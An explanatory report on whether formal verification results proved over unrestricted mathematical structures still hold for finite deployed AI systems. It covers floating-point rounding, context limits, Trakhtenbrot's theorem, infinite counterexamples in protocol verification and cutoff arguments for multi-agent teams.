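# Do formal guarantees proved for unrestricted models hold in finite deployments of AI systems?

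## What is being guaranteed, and what is finite about a deployment?

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof about how a system behaves. Engineers want one when they can't test every case, and over the past decade researchers have tried to give such proofs for neural networks as well as ordinary software. Most proofs, though, are about objects that no computer contains, such as collections of unlimited size, inputs of any length, runs that never end and numbers with infinitely many digits. A deployed AI system has fixed memory and a maximum input length, rounds its numbers, and eventually stops. Whether a proof about the mathematical object still holds for the machine depends on exactly what the proof claims and what the machine runs.

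Logicians and machine-learning researchers use the word "model" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* starts from sentences that are neither true nor false until someone supplies missing information, such as which objects the names refer to and which collection the word "all" ranges over. "Every robot has a charger" is such a sentence. Logicians call the missing information a structure, which in this case is a particular set of robots, a set of chargers, and a record of which charger belongs to which robot. A structure in which the sentence is true is a model of that sentence. In machine learning, a model is a program full of numerical weights that training has fitted to data. To keep the two apart, this report calls the logician's object a structure and the learned one a network or an AI model. Under unrestricted semantics, a claim is judged over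 all structures, including infinite ones. Under finite semantics, it is judged only over finite structures, and the verdict can differ.

### Properties, guarantees and verifiers

A formal guarantee about a neural network will probably cover a property such as robustness or fairness, rather than the correctness of its answers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of an image classifier for animals. Proving it correct would require an exact definition of which images show a dog, and with that definition the network would hardly be needed. Robustness and fairness do have exact definitions. A classifier is robust if small changes to an image don't change its label, and a network that ranks loan or job applicants is fair if sensitive features don't affect the ranking.

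*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual form of a safety property: if the input lies in this set, then the output lies in that set. For robustness, the input set contains every image within distance ε of a given image c, and the output set contains every output in which c's label scores highest.

A guarantee is a proved statement that every member of a stated class has a stated property. Bollig gives an example small enough to prove by hand, a network that takes two numbers and computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂. If x₁ is larger, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the sum is x₁; otherwise the first term is 0 and the sum is x₂. So for every pair of real numbers (the class), the output is at least as large as both inputs (the property). Bollig compares this with a network that has the same layout but different weights, and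 returns 3.049 for the pair (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Someone who tried only the first two pairs would think this network had the property too, but the third pair is a counterexample, since 92.79 is less than 93.

A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) allow it to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it confirms every true property. Either is trivial to get without the other, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "true" is complete.

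A verifier that tracks only the range in which each quantity lies is sound but incomplete. To check whether x − x is at least 0 when x is between 0 and 1, it subtracts one range from the other, gets a range from −1 to 1, and has to return "unknown", although the difference is always 0. Szász and colleagues point out the reverse case, a search for adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail), which is complete but unsound. The search tool returns "true" whenever it finds no such example, so it confirms every true property but can also confirm a false one if it misses the inputs that violate it.

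A verifier's soundness also depends on what its claims are about. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns every output the network can produce in its deployment environment. That environment includes the hardware, software, number format and order of operations, and in a wider sense the inputs, tools and surroundings.

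### What proofs leave open and deployments cap

The easiest bound to picture is the number of components. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, want to check that a team of identical robots meets its goal however many robots there are. This claim covers an infinite family of systems, one for each team size, whereas any actual warehouse has a fixed number of robots, say forty. Sometimes the number is left open because nobody knows it in advance, as in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), which deals with properties such as "never two agents in the restricted area". In logic, the counterpart of the team size is the number of objects in a structure.

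Proofs about language-processing networks often set no limit on input length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a given transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, accepts at least one input. One of their examples is a format check in which the network should accept a text only if a permitted value follows every occurrence of certain keywords. A violation could in principle occur in a text of any length. A deployed language model, however, can process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, and this limit is called its context window.

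Runs can also be endless, at least in theory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies agents that have a memory and act in an environment step by step. It separates unbounded properties, such as "the agent always stays in the safe region", from bounded ones, such as "the agent reaches its target within k steps". A delivery robot that works one shift and then shuts down has only bounded runs. A capped context window does not by itself limit the length of a language model's run. *Position* (Cui, Wei and He, 2026) describes how command-line coding agents can replace part of the earlier text with a summary when the window fills up, and then continue.

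People tend to forget that numerical precision is bounded. In theory, a network is a function on real numbers, but in practice it runs on fixed-width arithmetic, which gives each number a set number of bits. The main machine-learning libraries default to a 32-bit format, according to Manino and colleagues, and specialised chips may use 16 or 8 bits. A quantised network uses fixed-width arithmetic for both its weights and its computations, usually with few bits. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different numbers, so any other result must be rounded to one of those or overflow.

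### How a proved claim can fail to carry over

A property proved for every member of a class holds for any particular system in that class, even if the class is infinite and the system is small. For example, a proof about robot teams of every size holds for a team of forty. If the proof is correct, the guarantee can fail in deployment only if the theorem does not cover every member of the class or the deployed system does not belong to it.

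A claim that something exists or is possible, unlike a "for every" claim, can be true of a whole family of systems without being true of a given member. "Some number of robots can block the corridor" is true of the family if sixty robots can do it, but it doesn't follow that forty can. Many papers make a claim of this form about transformers, that they are Turing-complete. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and a collection of systems is Turing-complete if, for anything a Turing machine can compute, some system in the collection can compute it. A product, however, contains one transformer, with one context window and one numerical precision. Cui and colleagues object that the proofs often let the window or the precision grow with the input, and so establish only that a suitable transformer exists for each input length.

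Later work has weakened the assumptions without removing them all. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) keeps the precision fixed but still needs a context window at least as long as the input. Cui and colleagues accept such results as bounds on the resources a task needs. They also show that a fixed transformer can be part of a Turing-complete system if the software that manages its context is powerful enough. In the extreme case, that software can run arbitrary programs itself, so the system's Turing completeness does not depend on the transformer.

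Some guarantees contain a "there exists" inside a "for every". For example, a proof may show that on every endless run there is a step at which the robot reaches its charger. If that step is number 5,000 and the operator switches the robot off at step 1,000, the robot never reaches the charger. A guarantee that the robot is in the safe region at every step would still hold for this shorter run, because the proof covers the first thousand steps.

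Failure of membership is harder to spot. The standard case is floating-point numbers, the machine's version of decimals in scientific notation, with a fixed number of digits. Apart from a few special codes for infinity and error, every floating-point value is a real number. But a network adds and multiplies these values, and machine addition is a different operation from real addition, so laws that hold for all reals can fail. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down. Worked from left to right, this gives 0 because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, but reordering it as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

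So floating-point addition violates the law a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes among the axioms that define abelian groups. The real numbers with ordinary addition form an abelian group, but floating-point numbers with machine addition do not, so a theorem about every abelian group is not guaranteed to hold for them. Rounding can also change what a network computes. Given the inputs 1 and −2²⁴ in the common 32-bit format, Bollig's small maximum network loses the 1 to rounding and returns 0 instead of 1. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves something similar about transformers that get no information about token positions. With exact arithmetic, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, but with floating-point arithmetic this can fail.

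The proof for the maximum network covers every finite floating-point input, because each is a real number, but it does not cover the function the deployed network computes. Assumptions about the environment also help determine which systems a proof covers. Hosseini and colleagues reason about agents together with a rule that fixes which states of the environment can follow which, so their results do not cover a deployment whose environment breaks that rule.

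### Decidability and its price

A problem here means a family of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given network has a given property. It is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer to every question in the family, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. The classic undecidable problem is whether a given computer program will ever halt. Each individual question in an undecidable problem may still be answerable, but a sound verifier that always stops must return "unknown" for some of them.

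An undecidability result is a "there exists" claim, because it means that every algorithm fails on some member of the class, and that member may be nothing like the systems in use. Sälzer and colleagues prove that their question about accepting inputs is undecidable for a broad class of transformers when inputs can have any length, but decidable when the length is capped. Hosseini and colleagues find the same contrast between unbounded and bounded properties of their agents.

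However, the cap has to be a specific number. If structures can be any finite size, there are still infinitely many of them, and by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can decide which sentences of first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not") are true in all of them. A specific cap makes it possible in principle to check every case. In practice, two 32-bit inputs already allow 2⁶⁴ pairs, and a computer that checked a billion pairs a second would need almost six centuries to check them all.

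Complexity classes sort decidable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input length n. Growth like n² or n³ is polynomial, and growth like 2ⁿ is exponential.

- **NP** contains the problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does some input break this property?" is a typical case: the certificate is the input, and checking it means running the network once.
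- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Thirty robots with two states each have over a billion joint states, but a search can step through them while storing only a few at a time.
- **NEXPTIME** is like NP, except that the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. A length limit of thirty binary digits, for instance, can permit an input of a billion tokens.

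A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NP is contained in PSPACE, which is contained in NEXPTIME. NEXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithms. Most researchers expect the same of NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it.

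## When does a proof about all structures hold for the finite ones?

A proof that a sentence is true in every structure covers the finite ones too. But a proof that a set of rules is consistent may rest on an infinite structure, and then it gives no reason to think that a finite system can obey the rules. Similarly, when a verifier fails to prove a property, the only counterexamples may be infinite, in which case the property still holds in every system that anyone could build. Both problems arise even with a small set of rules about supervision.

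### Rules that no finite organisation can obey

Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents under three rules. In the formulas, S(x, y) means y supervises x. The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is", and ∧, → and ¬ mean "and", "implies" and "not".

1. Every agent has a supervisor: ∀x ∃y S(x, y).
2. Supervision is transitive, so a supervisor's supervisor is also one's own supervisor: ∀x ∀y ∀z (S(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → S(x, z)).
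3. No agent supervises itself: ∀x ¬S(x, x).

The natural numbers satisfy all three rules if each number's supervisors are all the larger numbers. The number 7 has a supervisor, for instance 8. Anything larger than 8 is also larger than 7, and no number is larger than itself.

No finite fleet satisfies the three rules unless it is empty, and logicians normally exclude empty structures. Take a fleet of n agents and pick any agent a₁. It has a supervisor a₂, who has a supervisor a₃, and so on up to aₙ₊₁. That makes n + 1 names for n agents, so two names must belong to the same agent. By transitivity the later one supervises the earlier one, so this agent supervises itself, which breaks rule 3. *The Fluted Fragment with Transitive Relations* (2020) uses the same three conditions as its example of a sentence that is "satisfiable, but not finitely satisfiable".

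A set of rules is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. Finding one structure in which all the rules are true is enough to prove this, because whatever follows from true sentences is true, and a contradiction never is. The natural numbers satisfy the supervision rules, so the rules are consistent, but the company's forty agents still cannot follow them. Consistency requires only that a structure of some size satisfy the rules, while the compliance team needs one with forty objects. The team could get one by exempting a single agent at the top from rule 1.

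The same example also gives a property that holds in every finite structure but not in every structure, namely that the organisation breaks at least one of the three rules. The argument with n + 1 names proves this for all finite organisations, and the natural numbers are an infinite counterexample.

### Which truths a search can list

Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every first-order sentence that is true in all structures has a formal proof. A computer can check such a proof line by line, so a program can go through all finite texts in order of length and print the conclusion of each one that is a correct proof. It will eventually print every sentence that is true in all structures. But if a sentence is false in some structure, the program keeps searching without ever reporting this. Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether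 it is true in all structures.

For finite structures, a program can instead list the sentences that fail in at least one of them. It tries all structures with one object, then all those with two, and so on. With a single two-place relation such as supervision, n agents form n² ordered pairs, each of which is either in the relation or not. That gives 2 possible structures for one agent, 16 for two, 512 for three and over 33 million for five. Checking them all soon becomes impractical, but there are finitely many of each size, and checking a sentence in any one of them takes a finite number of steps. If a sentence is false in some finite structure, the program will therefore eventually find such a structure.

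In 1950 Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can do the same for the sentences that are true in all finite structures. Finite semantics therefore has no counterpart to Gödel's theorem, and the two semantics are mirror images of each other:

| Structures considered | Sentences true in all of them | Sentences false in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All structures | A program can list them | No program can list them |
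| Finite structures only | No program can list them | A program can list them |

The problem gets harder when only finite structures count. Fewer structures means fewer possible counterexamples, so more sentences count as true, and the extra ones are true only because the structures are finite. First-order proofs can't use finiteness as an assumption. As Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham (2024) point out in *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic*, a first-order sentence can limit the number of objects to any particular k by listing k objects and saying that every object is one of them. But no first-order sentence is true in exactly the finite structures.

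This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, which also holds for infinite collections of sentences. Suppose such a sentence F existed. Adding the sentences "there are at least 2 objects", "there are at least 3 objects" and so on for every number gives a collection that no structure satisfies, so by the theorem a contradiction can be proved from it. That proof is finite, so it uses only some of these sentences, say those up to "there are at least 1,000 objects". But a structure with 1,000 objects satisfies F and all of those, and sentences that are true in the same structure can't lead to a contradiction, so F can't exist.

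### Trakhtenbrot's proof

The usual proof turns the halting problem into a question about finite structures. The tape of a Turing machine M is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. M starts in its initial state on the first cell, with every cell set to 0, and a finite table of instructions determines each step. The aim is to write a sentence φ that is true in some finite structure exactly when M halts.

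The objects of the structure serve both as moments in time and as cells on the tape. One relation puts them in order. Others record which symbol is in cell s at time t, and whether M is at cell s in state q at time t. The sentence φ then combines these conditions:

- The order is linear and has a first object.
- At the first moment, every cell contains 0 and M is on the first cell in its initial state.
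- At every moment, each cell contains exactly one symbol, and M is in exactly one state at exactly one cell.
- Each moment's record follows from the previous one by M's table of instructions.
- At some moment, M is in a halting state.

If M halts after k steps, a structure with k + 1 objects satisfies φ, because the run has k + 1 moments and M can't get past the first k + 1 cells in k steps. For example, a three-step run fits into a grid of four moments by four cells. Conversely, suppose φ is true in some finite structure. Its objects form a line from first to last, the record for the first moment is M's starting position, and each later record follows from the one before. The structure therefore contains M's actual run, including a halting state, so M halts.

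Suppose a program could list every sentence that is true in all finite structures. We could run it alongside M. If M halts, we would see it halt. If M never halts, ¬φ is true in every finite structure and would eventually appear on the list. Either way we would learn whether M halts, so this procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof works only if the structures are finite. An infinite order can contain moments that cannot be reached from the start in any finite number of steps. If the record shows M in a halting state at those moments, φ can be true even though M actually runs forever. Similar unreachable objects cause problems in verifying real protocols.

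The proof also shows that no algorithm can calculate, for every sentence, a size beyond which there is no need to search for its smallest finite structure. A structure that satisfies φ needs an object for every moment of the run, and a machine with a short table can run for an extremely long time before it halts. An algorithm that computed such a size for every sentence would therefore solve the halting problem.

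*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (2021) presents a fully computer-checked version of the proof. This version starts from a different undecidable problem, a puzzle about matching strings. The paper also classifies which vocabularies make the finite question undecidable. One two-place relation is enough, so the theorem applies even to sentences whose only relation is supervision.

### Three outcomes for a verifier

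Consider a verifier that has to find out whether a property holds in all finite structures. The obvious design is to run the proof search and the search for finite counterexamples side by side. There are three possibilities:

1. The property is true in all structures. The proof search finds a proof, which covers the finite structures as well.
2. The property is false in some finite structure. The counterexample search finds one.
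3. The property is true in all finite structures but false in an infinite one. There is no proof and no finite counterexample, so neither search ever stops.

The breach claim belongs to the third group. The proof search can't succeed because the natural numbers are a counterexample. The counterexample search goes through 2 structures, then 16, then 512, and never finds anything. If the verifier has a time limit, it returns "unknown", and the user can't tell whether the property holds for all finite structures but not all infinite ones, or whether the verifier needed more time.

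Extra proof rules can help with particular finite-only truths. A person can prove the breach claim in a few lines by counting agents, and a program could have a rule for that kind of counting. But no set of rules that a computer can apply is both correct about finite structures and able to prove every finite-only truth. A program with such rules could list everything that is true in all finite structures, which no program can do.

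A verifier is never left in the third situation if the deployment has a known maximum number of components. For example, the sentence "if there are at most forty agents, at least one of the three rules is broken" is true in every structure, including infinite ones, where the "if" part is false. By Gödel's completeness theorem it therefore has a proof, which a search will eventually find. This matters for arguments about AI alignment that use Trakhtenbrot's theorem. However, the proof does not extend to forty-one agents, and checking every case by brute force is infeasible even for forty, because the number of possible supervision relations has 482 digits.

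### Where the two semantics agree

The third possibility never arises for some kinds of sentence. A class of sentences has the finite model property if every sentence in it that is true in some structure is also true in a finite one. If the sentence describing a counterexample to a property belongs to such a class, the property has a finite counterexample whenever it has any counterexample. The property therefore holds in all structures exactly when it holds in all finite ones, and one of the two searches must eventually stop.

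The best-known class of this kind is the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. Its sentences have the form ∃x₁…∃xₘ ∀y₁…∀yₙ ψ, where ψ contains no quantifiers, so every "there is" comes before every "for every". They can include names for particular objects but not function symbols (expressions such as "the supervisor of x", which lead from one object to another).

If such a sentence is true in some structure, it is also true in one with at most m + c objects, where c is the number of names (or one object, if m and c are both 0). The original structure has m objects that make the "there is" part true, and the smaller one keeps only these and the c named objects. The "for every" part was true of all the original objects, so it is true of those that remain. The sentence has no function symbols, so nothing in it refers to a removed object.

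As an example, take the claim that two agents can never supervise each other if supervision is transitive and no agent supervises itself. A counterexample would satisfy this sentence:

∃a ∃b ∀x ∀y ∀z [S(a, b) ∧ S(b, a) ∧ ¬S(x, x) ∧ (S(x, y) ∧ S(y, z) → S(x, z))]

Here m is 2 and c is 0, so if there is any counterexample, there is one with at most two agents. One agent allows 2 relations and two agents allow 16, which makes 18 structures to check. None is a counterexample, because S(a, b) and S(b, a) together give S(a, a) by transitivity. Those 18 checks prove the claim for organisations of every size, including infinite ones. If the sentence also named a particular agent, the bound would rise to three agents, and there would be 2 + 16 + 512 = 530 relations to check, each with every possible choice of the named agent.

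Deciding whether a Bernays–Schönfinkel sentence is true in some structure still takes a lot of computation in general, because the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. The number of objects is no larger than the length of the sentence, but a relation can have many places, and a ten-place relation on ten objects has ten billion entries.

Rule 1 of the supervision example is outside the class because in "every agent has a supervisor", the "there is" comes after the "for every". If we rewrite the rule with a function f that picks a supervisor for each agent, an agent a leads to f(a), f(f(a)), f(f(f(a))) and so on, with no limit on the number of objects these expressions refer to. *An Infinite Needle in a Finite Haystack* (Elad, Padon and Shoham, 2023) describes the boundary in these terms. Verification researchers work with a larger version of the class, called EPR (short for "effectively propositional"),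 which distinguishes several sorts of object and allows functions as long as they never lead from a sort back to itself. Suppose every AI agent needs a human supervisor and humans need none. Two agents a and b then lead only to the humans f(a) and f(b), so four objects are enough. If the humans need human supervisors too, there is again no limit on the number of objects.

Breaking these restrictions doesn't always make the finite question undecidable. First-order sentences that use only two variables have the finite model property, but they lose it once the language includes a relation that is transitive by definition, because the supervision rules can then be written with two variables. *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation* (2017) proves that an algorithm can still decide whether a sentence of this language is true in some finite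 structure. The proven upper bound on the running time is triply exponential for a nondeterministic algorithm. *On the satisfiability problem for fragments of two-variable logic* (2018) withdrew an earlier claim to have an algorithm for structures of any size, finite or infinite, and left that problem open.

### Infinite counterexamples in practice

Engineers encounter statements that hold in every finite structure but fail in some infinite one when they verify distributed protocols, the procedures separate computers use to coordinate their work. First-order logic suits these protocols because "for every node" covers networks of any size. Automatic solvers look for a structure that violates the property being verified. Lotan and colleagues call a violation spurious if it occurs only in an infinite structure, because real networks are finite.

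Lotan and colleagues give the example of a protocol whose nodes form a tree. A node terminates once all its children have reported terminating, and then reports to its own parent. The goal is to prove that if the root has terminated, every node has. In a finite tree, this follows by going down from the root one step at a time. But it can fail in an infinite tree whose nodes are 0 and the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where larger numbers are descendants of smaller ones and 0 is the root. The parent of 1 is 1/2 and the parent of 1/2 is 1/4, but 0 has no children, because there is always another fraction between it and any given node. The root therefore has no reports to wait for and terminates immediately, while every other node is still running. This structure satisfies all the first-order axioms that they use to describe a tree.

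Infinite structures can also block a proof when the system is safe. The standard method is to find an inductive invariant, a property that is true at the start and preserved by every step. The solver looks for a step from a state that has the property to one that doesn't. Elad and colleagues illustrate the problem with an "Echo Machine" that works in numbered rounds. In the start round it reads a value and echoes it, and in any other round it may only repeat a value from an earlier round, so all the echoed values should be identical. Their invariant combines this property with the condition that every value echoed after the start round was also echoed in an earlier round.

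If the rounds are 0, 1, 2, ..., this works, because following a value back from round 12 leads to round 0 in at most twelve steps. But the solver also considers orders with infinitely many rounds between the start and any later round. In such an order, there could be a state where all of those rounds have echoed the value 7 and the start round has echoed nothing. Each 7 has an earlier 7 to justify it, so the invariant is true. If the machine then performs its start round and echoes 5, the values no longer agree. A real run could never reach that state, even with infinitely many rounds available, because the first echo has to be in the start round. The induction proof still fails, because it must cover every state that satisfies the invariant.

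The same thing happens with Paxos, a widely used protocol that lets a group of computers agree on a value. Elad and colleagues found that the natural first-order description of Paxos allows an infinite chain of rounds, which breaks the proof. Ordinary solvers did not detect this. The team collected 21 examples from distributed protocols and linked lists, and on every one the solvers Z3, cvc5 and Vampire either reached a ten-minute limit or returned "unknown". The team's own tool, FEST, found an infinite counterexample for each, in anywhere from under a tenth of a second to a little over two minutes. The team had picked cases where they expected infinite counterexamples, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. *Experiments on Infinite Model Finding in SMT Solving* (2023) also found that leading solvers fail on very small problems of this kind, so the weakness of ordinary solvers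 is not specific to these cases.

FEST can produce infinite structures because many of these structures repeat a pattern. It groups the repeating objects into a single node that stands for a set of integers, and describes their relations with arithmetic formulas. For the supervision rules, one node for the integers from 0 upwards would be enough, with "y supervises x" defined as x < y. Rule 1 then becomes "for every integer x ≥ 0 there is an integer y ≥ 0 with x < y". Statements like this, which use only addition and comparison, are decidable. Some infinite structures have no such compact description, so FEST can miss them.

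An earlier method, from *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017), gave users only indirect evidence of an infinite counterexample. It limits how often the solver may apply each "for every" statement, which produces finite structures that only partly satisfy the description. If these structures keep growing as the limit is raised, the cause may be an infinite counterexample.

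### Getting rid of the infinite cases

One remedy is to rewrite the protocol so that every sentence falls into EPR. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) does this for Paxos and several variants, and gives the first machine-checked safety proofs for three of those variants. Any counterexample is then guaranteed to be finite, so an engineer can inspect it. However, people have to do the rewriting by hand, and Elad and colleagues call it creative and tricky.

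The other common remedy is to keep the natural description and add an axiom that is true in finite structures. For the Echo Machine, Elad and colleagues add the axiom that if a value is ever echoed, there is a first round in which it is echoed. That round must be the start round, because an echo in any other round requires an earlier echo. With this axiom, existing solvers complete the proof.

*Axe ’Em* (Elad and Shoham, 2024) turns this into a general method for structures with an order. In a finite ordered structure, if any object has a given property, then some object with that property has no other such object below it, and some object with it has none above it. Each property therefore gives two axioms that are true in every finite ordered structure, so adding them can't rule out a finite counterexample.

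The method settles the breach claim with one axiom. Rules 2 and 3 make supervision an order, with supervisors above the agents they supervise. When the upward axiom is applied to a property that every agent has, such as being identical to itself, it becomes "there is an agent with no supervisor", which contradicts rule 1. A solver can therefore prove in a few steps that no structure satisfies the axiom and all three rules. Since the axiom is true in every finite organisation that obeys rules 2 and 3, the breach claim holds for all finite organisations. The downward axiom would not have been enough, because the natural numbers have a least element.

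Choosing the right properties is difficult because there are infinitely many. Elad and Shoham built a tool that either tries simple formulas one after another or takes its candidates from a spurious counterexample that FEST has found. The first approach verified 15 of their 20 examples and the second 13, usually in less time. Neither could verify the full versions of Paxos and its variants, the five examples closest to real systems. For the main variant, Elad and Shoham checked by hand that the generated axiom is sufficient for a proof, but the solvers still failed to find that proof because they didn't find the right objects to apply the "for every" statements to. Elad and Shoham also prove that a finite set of such axioms is always enough for a restricted class of sentences with one linearly ordered sort, so the finite question is decidable for that class. Only four of their examples belong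 to it.

They also argue that infinite structures can be ignored when the property is a safety property, because a run that violates such a property does so after finitely many steps, when only finitely many rounds have been active. For Paxos, a proof that covers every finite number of rounds is therefore enough.

Lotan and colleagues avoid the infinite cases by induction on the size of the structure. In their tree protocol, a violation in any finite tree with more than two nodes implies a violation in a tree with one node fewer, so they only need to check trees with one or two nodes. *Finite Model Finding for Parameterized Verification* (Lisitsa, 2010) shows that small structures can themselves serve as safety proofs for systems with any number of components.

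## Do checks on few components or short runs settle larger or endless ones?

A company that builds delivery robots can exhaustively check a team of three, perhaps even ten, but a customer may buy three hundred. It can also check every run of fifty steps, but the robots will take millions. Sometimes a mathematical argument shows that the result of a small check also holds for larger teams or longer runs. Without such an argument, the result holds only for the team sizes and run lengths checked.

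### One property, any number of agents

Parameterised verification checks whether a property holds for every number of components. Engineers write a template, a program that every agent runs a copy of, and rules for how the copies interact. The team with n copies is written T(n). If each agent has finitely many states, so does T(n), and a model checker (a program that explores every state a system can reach) can determine whether T(n) has the property for any given n.

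In 1986 Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds for every number of agents. The reason is that a row of n agents can simulate a Turing machine on a tape of n cells. Each agent stores one cell, plus whether the machine is at that cell and in which state. Neighbours pass the machine's position to each other according to its instructions, and the team stops if the machine would move past the last agent. If the machine uses exactly 5,000 cells before it halts, every team of up to 4,999 agents passes the check "no agent ever records a halting state", and the team of 5,000 fails it. If the machine never halts, every team passes. An algorithm that could decide whether every team passes would therefore solve the halting problem.

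### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of components such that, if a property holds for all systems up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. A cutoff always exists trivially, because the size of the smallest system that fails is a cutoff, as is 1 if no system fails. Finding a cutoff without checking every size is hard and requires a proof about how the components interact.

Suppose some robots stand in a ring around a loading bay that only one of them may enter at a time. They all run the same program, which may contain mistakes, and each works at its own pace. They interact only by passing a single token, always to the neighbour on the right. A robot is supposed to enter the bay only while it holds the token. We want to know whether two robots, A and B, can ever be in the bay together.

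In a ring of twelve where this happens, the other ten robots fill the two gaps between A and B, say seven in one gap and three in the other. A and B can't see into a gap. They notice only that the token goes in at one end and comes out at the other some time later. One robot can produce the same effect by keeping the token for as long as the seven did and then passing it on. Replacing the seven by one robot and the three by another gives a ring of four in which A and B make the same moves and end up in the bay together. If A and B are neighbours, one gap is empty and the replacement gives a ring of three. A failure in any larger ring therefore also appears in a ring of three or four, so checking the rings of two, three and four is enough to cover all sizes. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi published cutoffs of this kind for token rings in 1995.

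The argument holds only if the token carries no information. Suppose instead that it carries an 8-bit count, which one robot sets to 1 on each lap and every other robot increases by 1, and the program fails when the count wraps round to 0. This can happen only in rings of 256 or more robots, so checking rings of up to four robots doesn't reveal the error. One robot can no longer replace seven, because it adds 1 to the count, whereas seven robots add 7.

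Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove a cutoff for teams in which each robot either acts alone or takes part in a step that all robots make together. The cutoff is simply the number of different agents the property mentions, so it is 2 for a property that begins "for every two robots i and j". Their proof shows that robots 1 and 2 can do the same things in a team of two as in a larger team:

- **From the larger team to the team of two.** Delete everyone except robots 1 and 2. Whenever a deleted robot acted alone, the team of two does nothing for a step.
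- **From the team of two to the larger team.** Let each extra robot copy robot 1. When robot 1 acts alone, the extra robots do the same thing one after another, so they are ready for the next joint step.

The two teams' runs match except that some states last more steps in one team than in the other, so the property must not mention "the next step". Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that a property that mentions it can be used to count the agents, and that the problem then becomes undecidable again.

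In their example, each robot moves along a track of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, with a sensor that may be wrong by one. A robot halts once its sensor shows 3 or more, which should leave it in the goal region, positions 2 to 4. One property is that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is in the goal region, meaning that this is true in every state of the team that looks the same to that robot. With the cutoff, their tool proved the property for every team size by checking two robots, which took under 0.1 seconds. Without it, the model checker had not finished building the state space for 90 robots after an hour. The check on two robots also refuted a stronger claim, that a halted robot knows the others have halted, because two sensors at the same position can give different readings.

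### Teams with neural controllers

These robots follow a small hand-written program. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the approach to agents that perceive through a neural network. The network turns the states of the agent and its surroundings into a percept, and an ordinary program determines which actions the percept allows. After each step, an agent can observe which actions occurred, but not which agents performed them or how many did.

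The agents can't count each other, so one artificial "zero-one" agent can stand for any number of them. Kouvaros and colleagues build an abstract system from this agent, the environment and m ordinary agents, where m is the number of agents the property mentions. The abstract system can do everything that any team of more than m agents can do, so checking it and the team of m is enough to prove that something holds on every run for every team size. For a claim that some suitable run exists, they find a team large enough to reproduce the abstract system's behaviour for the required number of steps, and check every team up to that size.

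They tried this on a game in which agents guard a colony. Guarding costs an agent health and resting restores it, but if nobody guards, everyone loses health, and an agent with none left dies. The extended abstract of the same paper gives the results for periods of three, four and five steps. Colonies of three or more agents have a run on which the colony is still alive at the end, and smaller colonies do not. They call three an emergence threshold, meaning that the property holds for every team of that size or larger. They also found that every colony has a run on which it dies. Both results cover colonies of any size, although the tool had to examine only the abstract system and colonies of up to three agents.

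Someone who tested only one and two agents would have concluded that colonies can't survive, so small checks can also be too pessimistic. The game is simple, though, and five steps is a short time. The steps are limited because verifying these systems is undecidable for properties with no step limit.

### What part of a system can reveal

Even when nobody has found a cutoff, searching part of the system can settle some claims. In *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013) study agents that carry out a business process on a shared database, for instance by creating and paying purchase orders. New orders can always arrive, so there are infinitely many possible states. They choose a bound b, keep only the states that contain at most b different values, and remove every step that leads to a state with more.

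Suppose a search limited to states with at most b = 20 values finds a run in which an agent ships an order that nobody has paid for. The full system contains every state and step of that run, so it has the same fault. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that this transfer works for every claim that is only about the existence of some run or state. A claim about all runs may not transfer. For example, "No state contains more than 20 values" is true in the restricted system, which excludes larger states, but false in the full system if the database can keep growing. Anyone looking for a fault can raise b and search again, but Belardinelli and colleagues describe this procedure as "sound but clearly not complete", since it may go on forever without an answer.

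*Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026) similarly proves that a witness or counterexample found in a partial structure, which leaves some facts open, remains valid in every larger structure that extends it. A partial structure can settle a claim about all next steps this way only at states where it already contains every next step.

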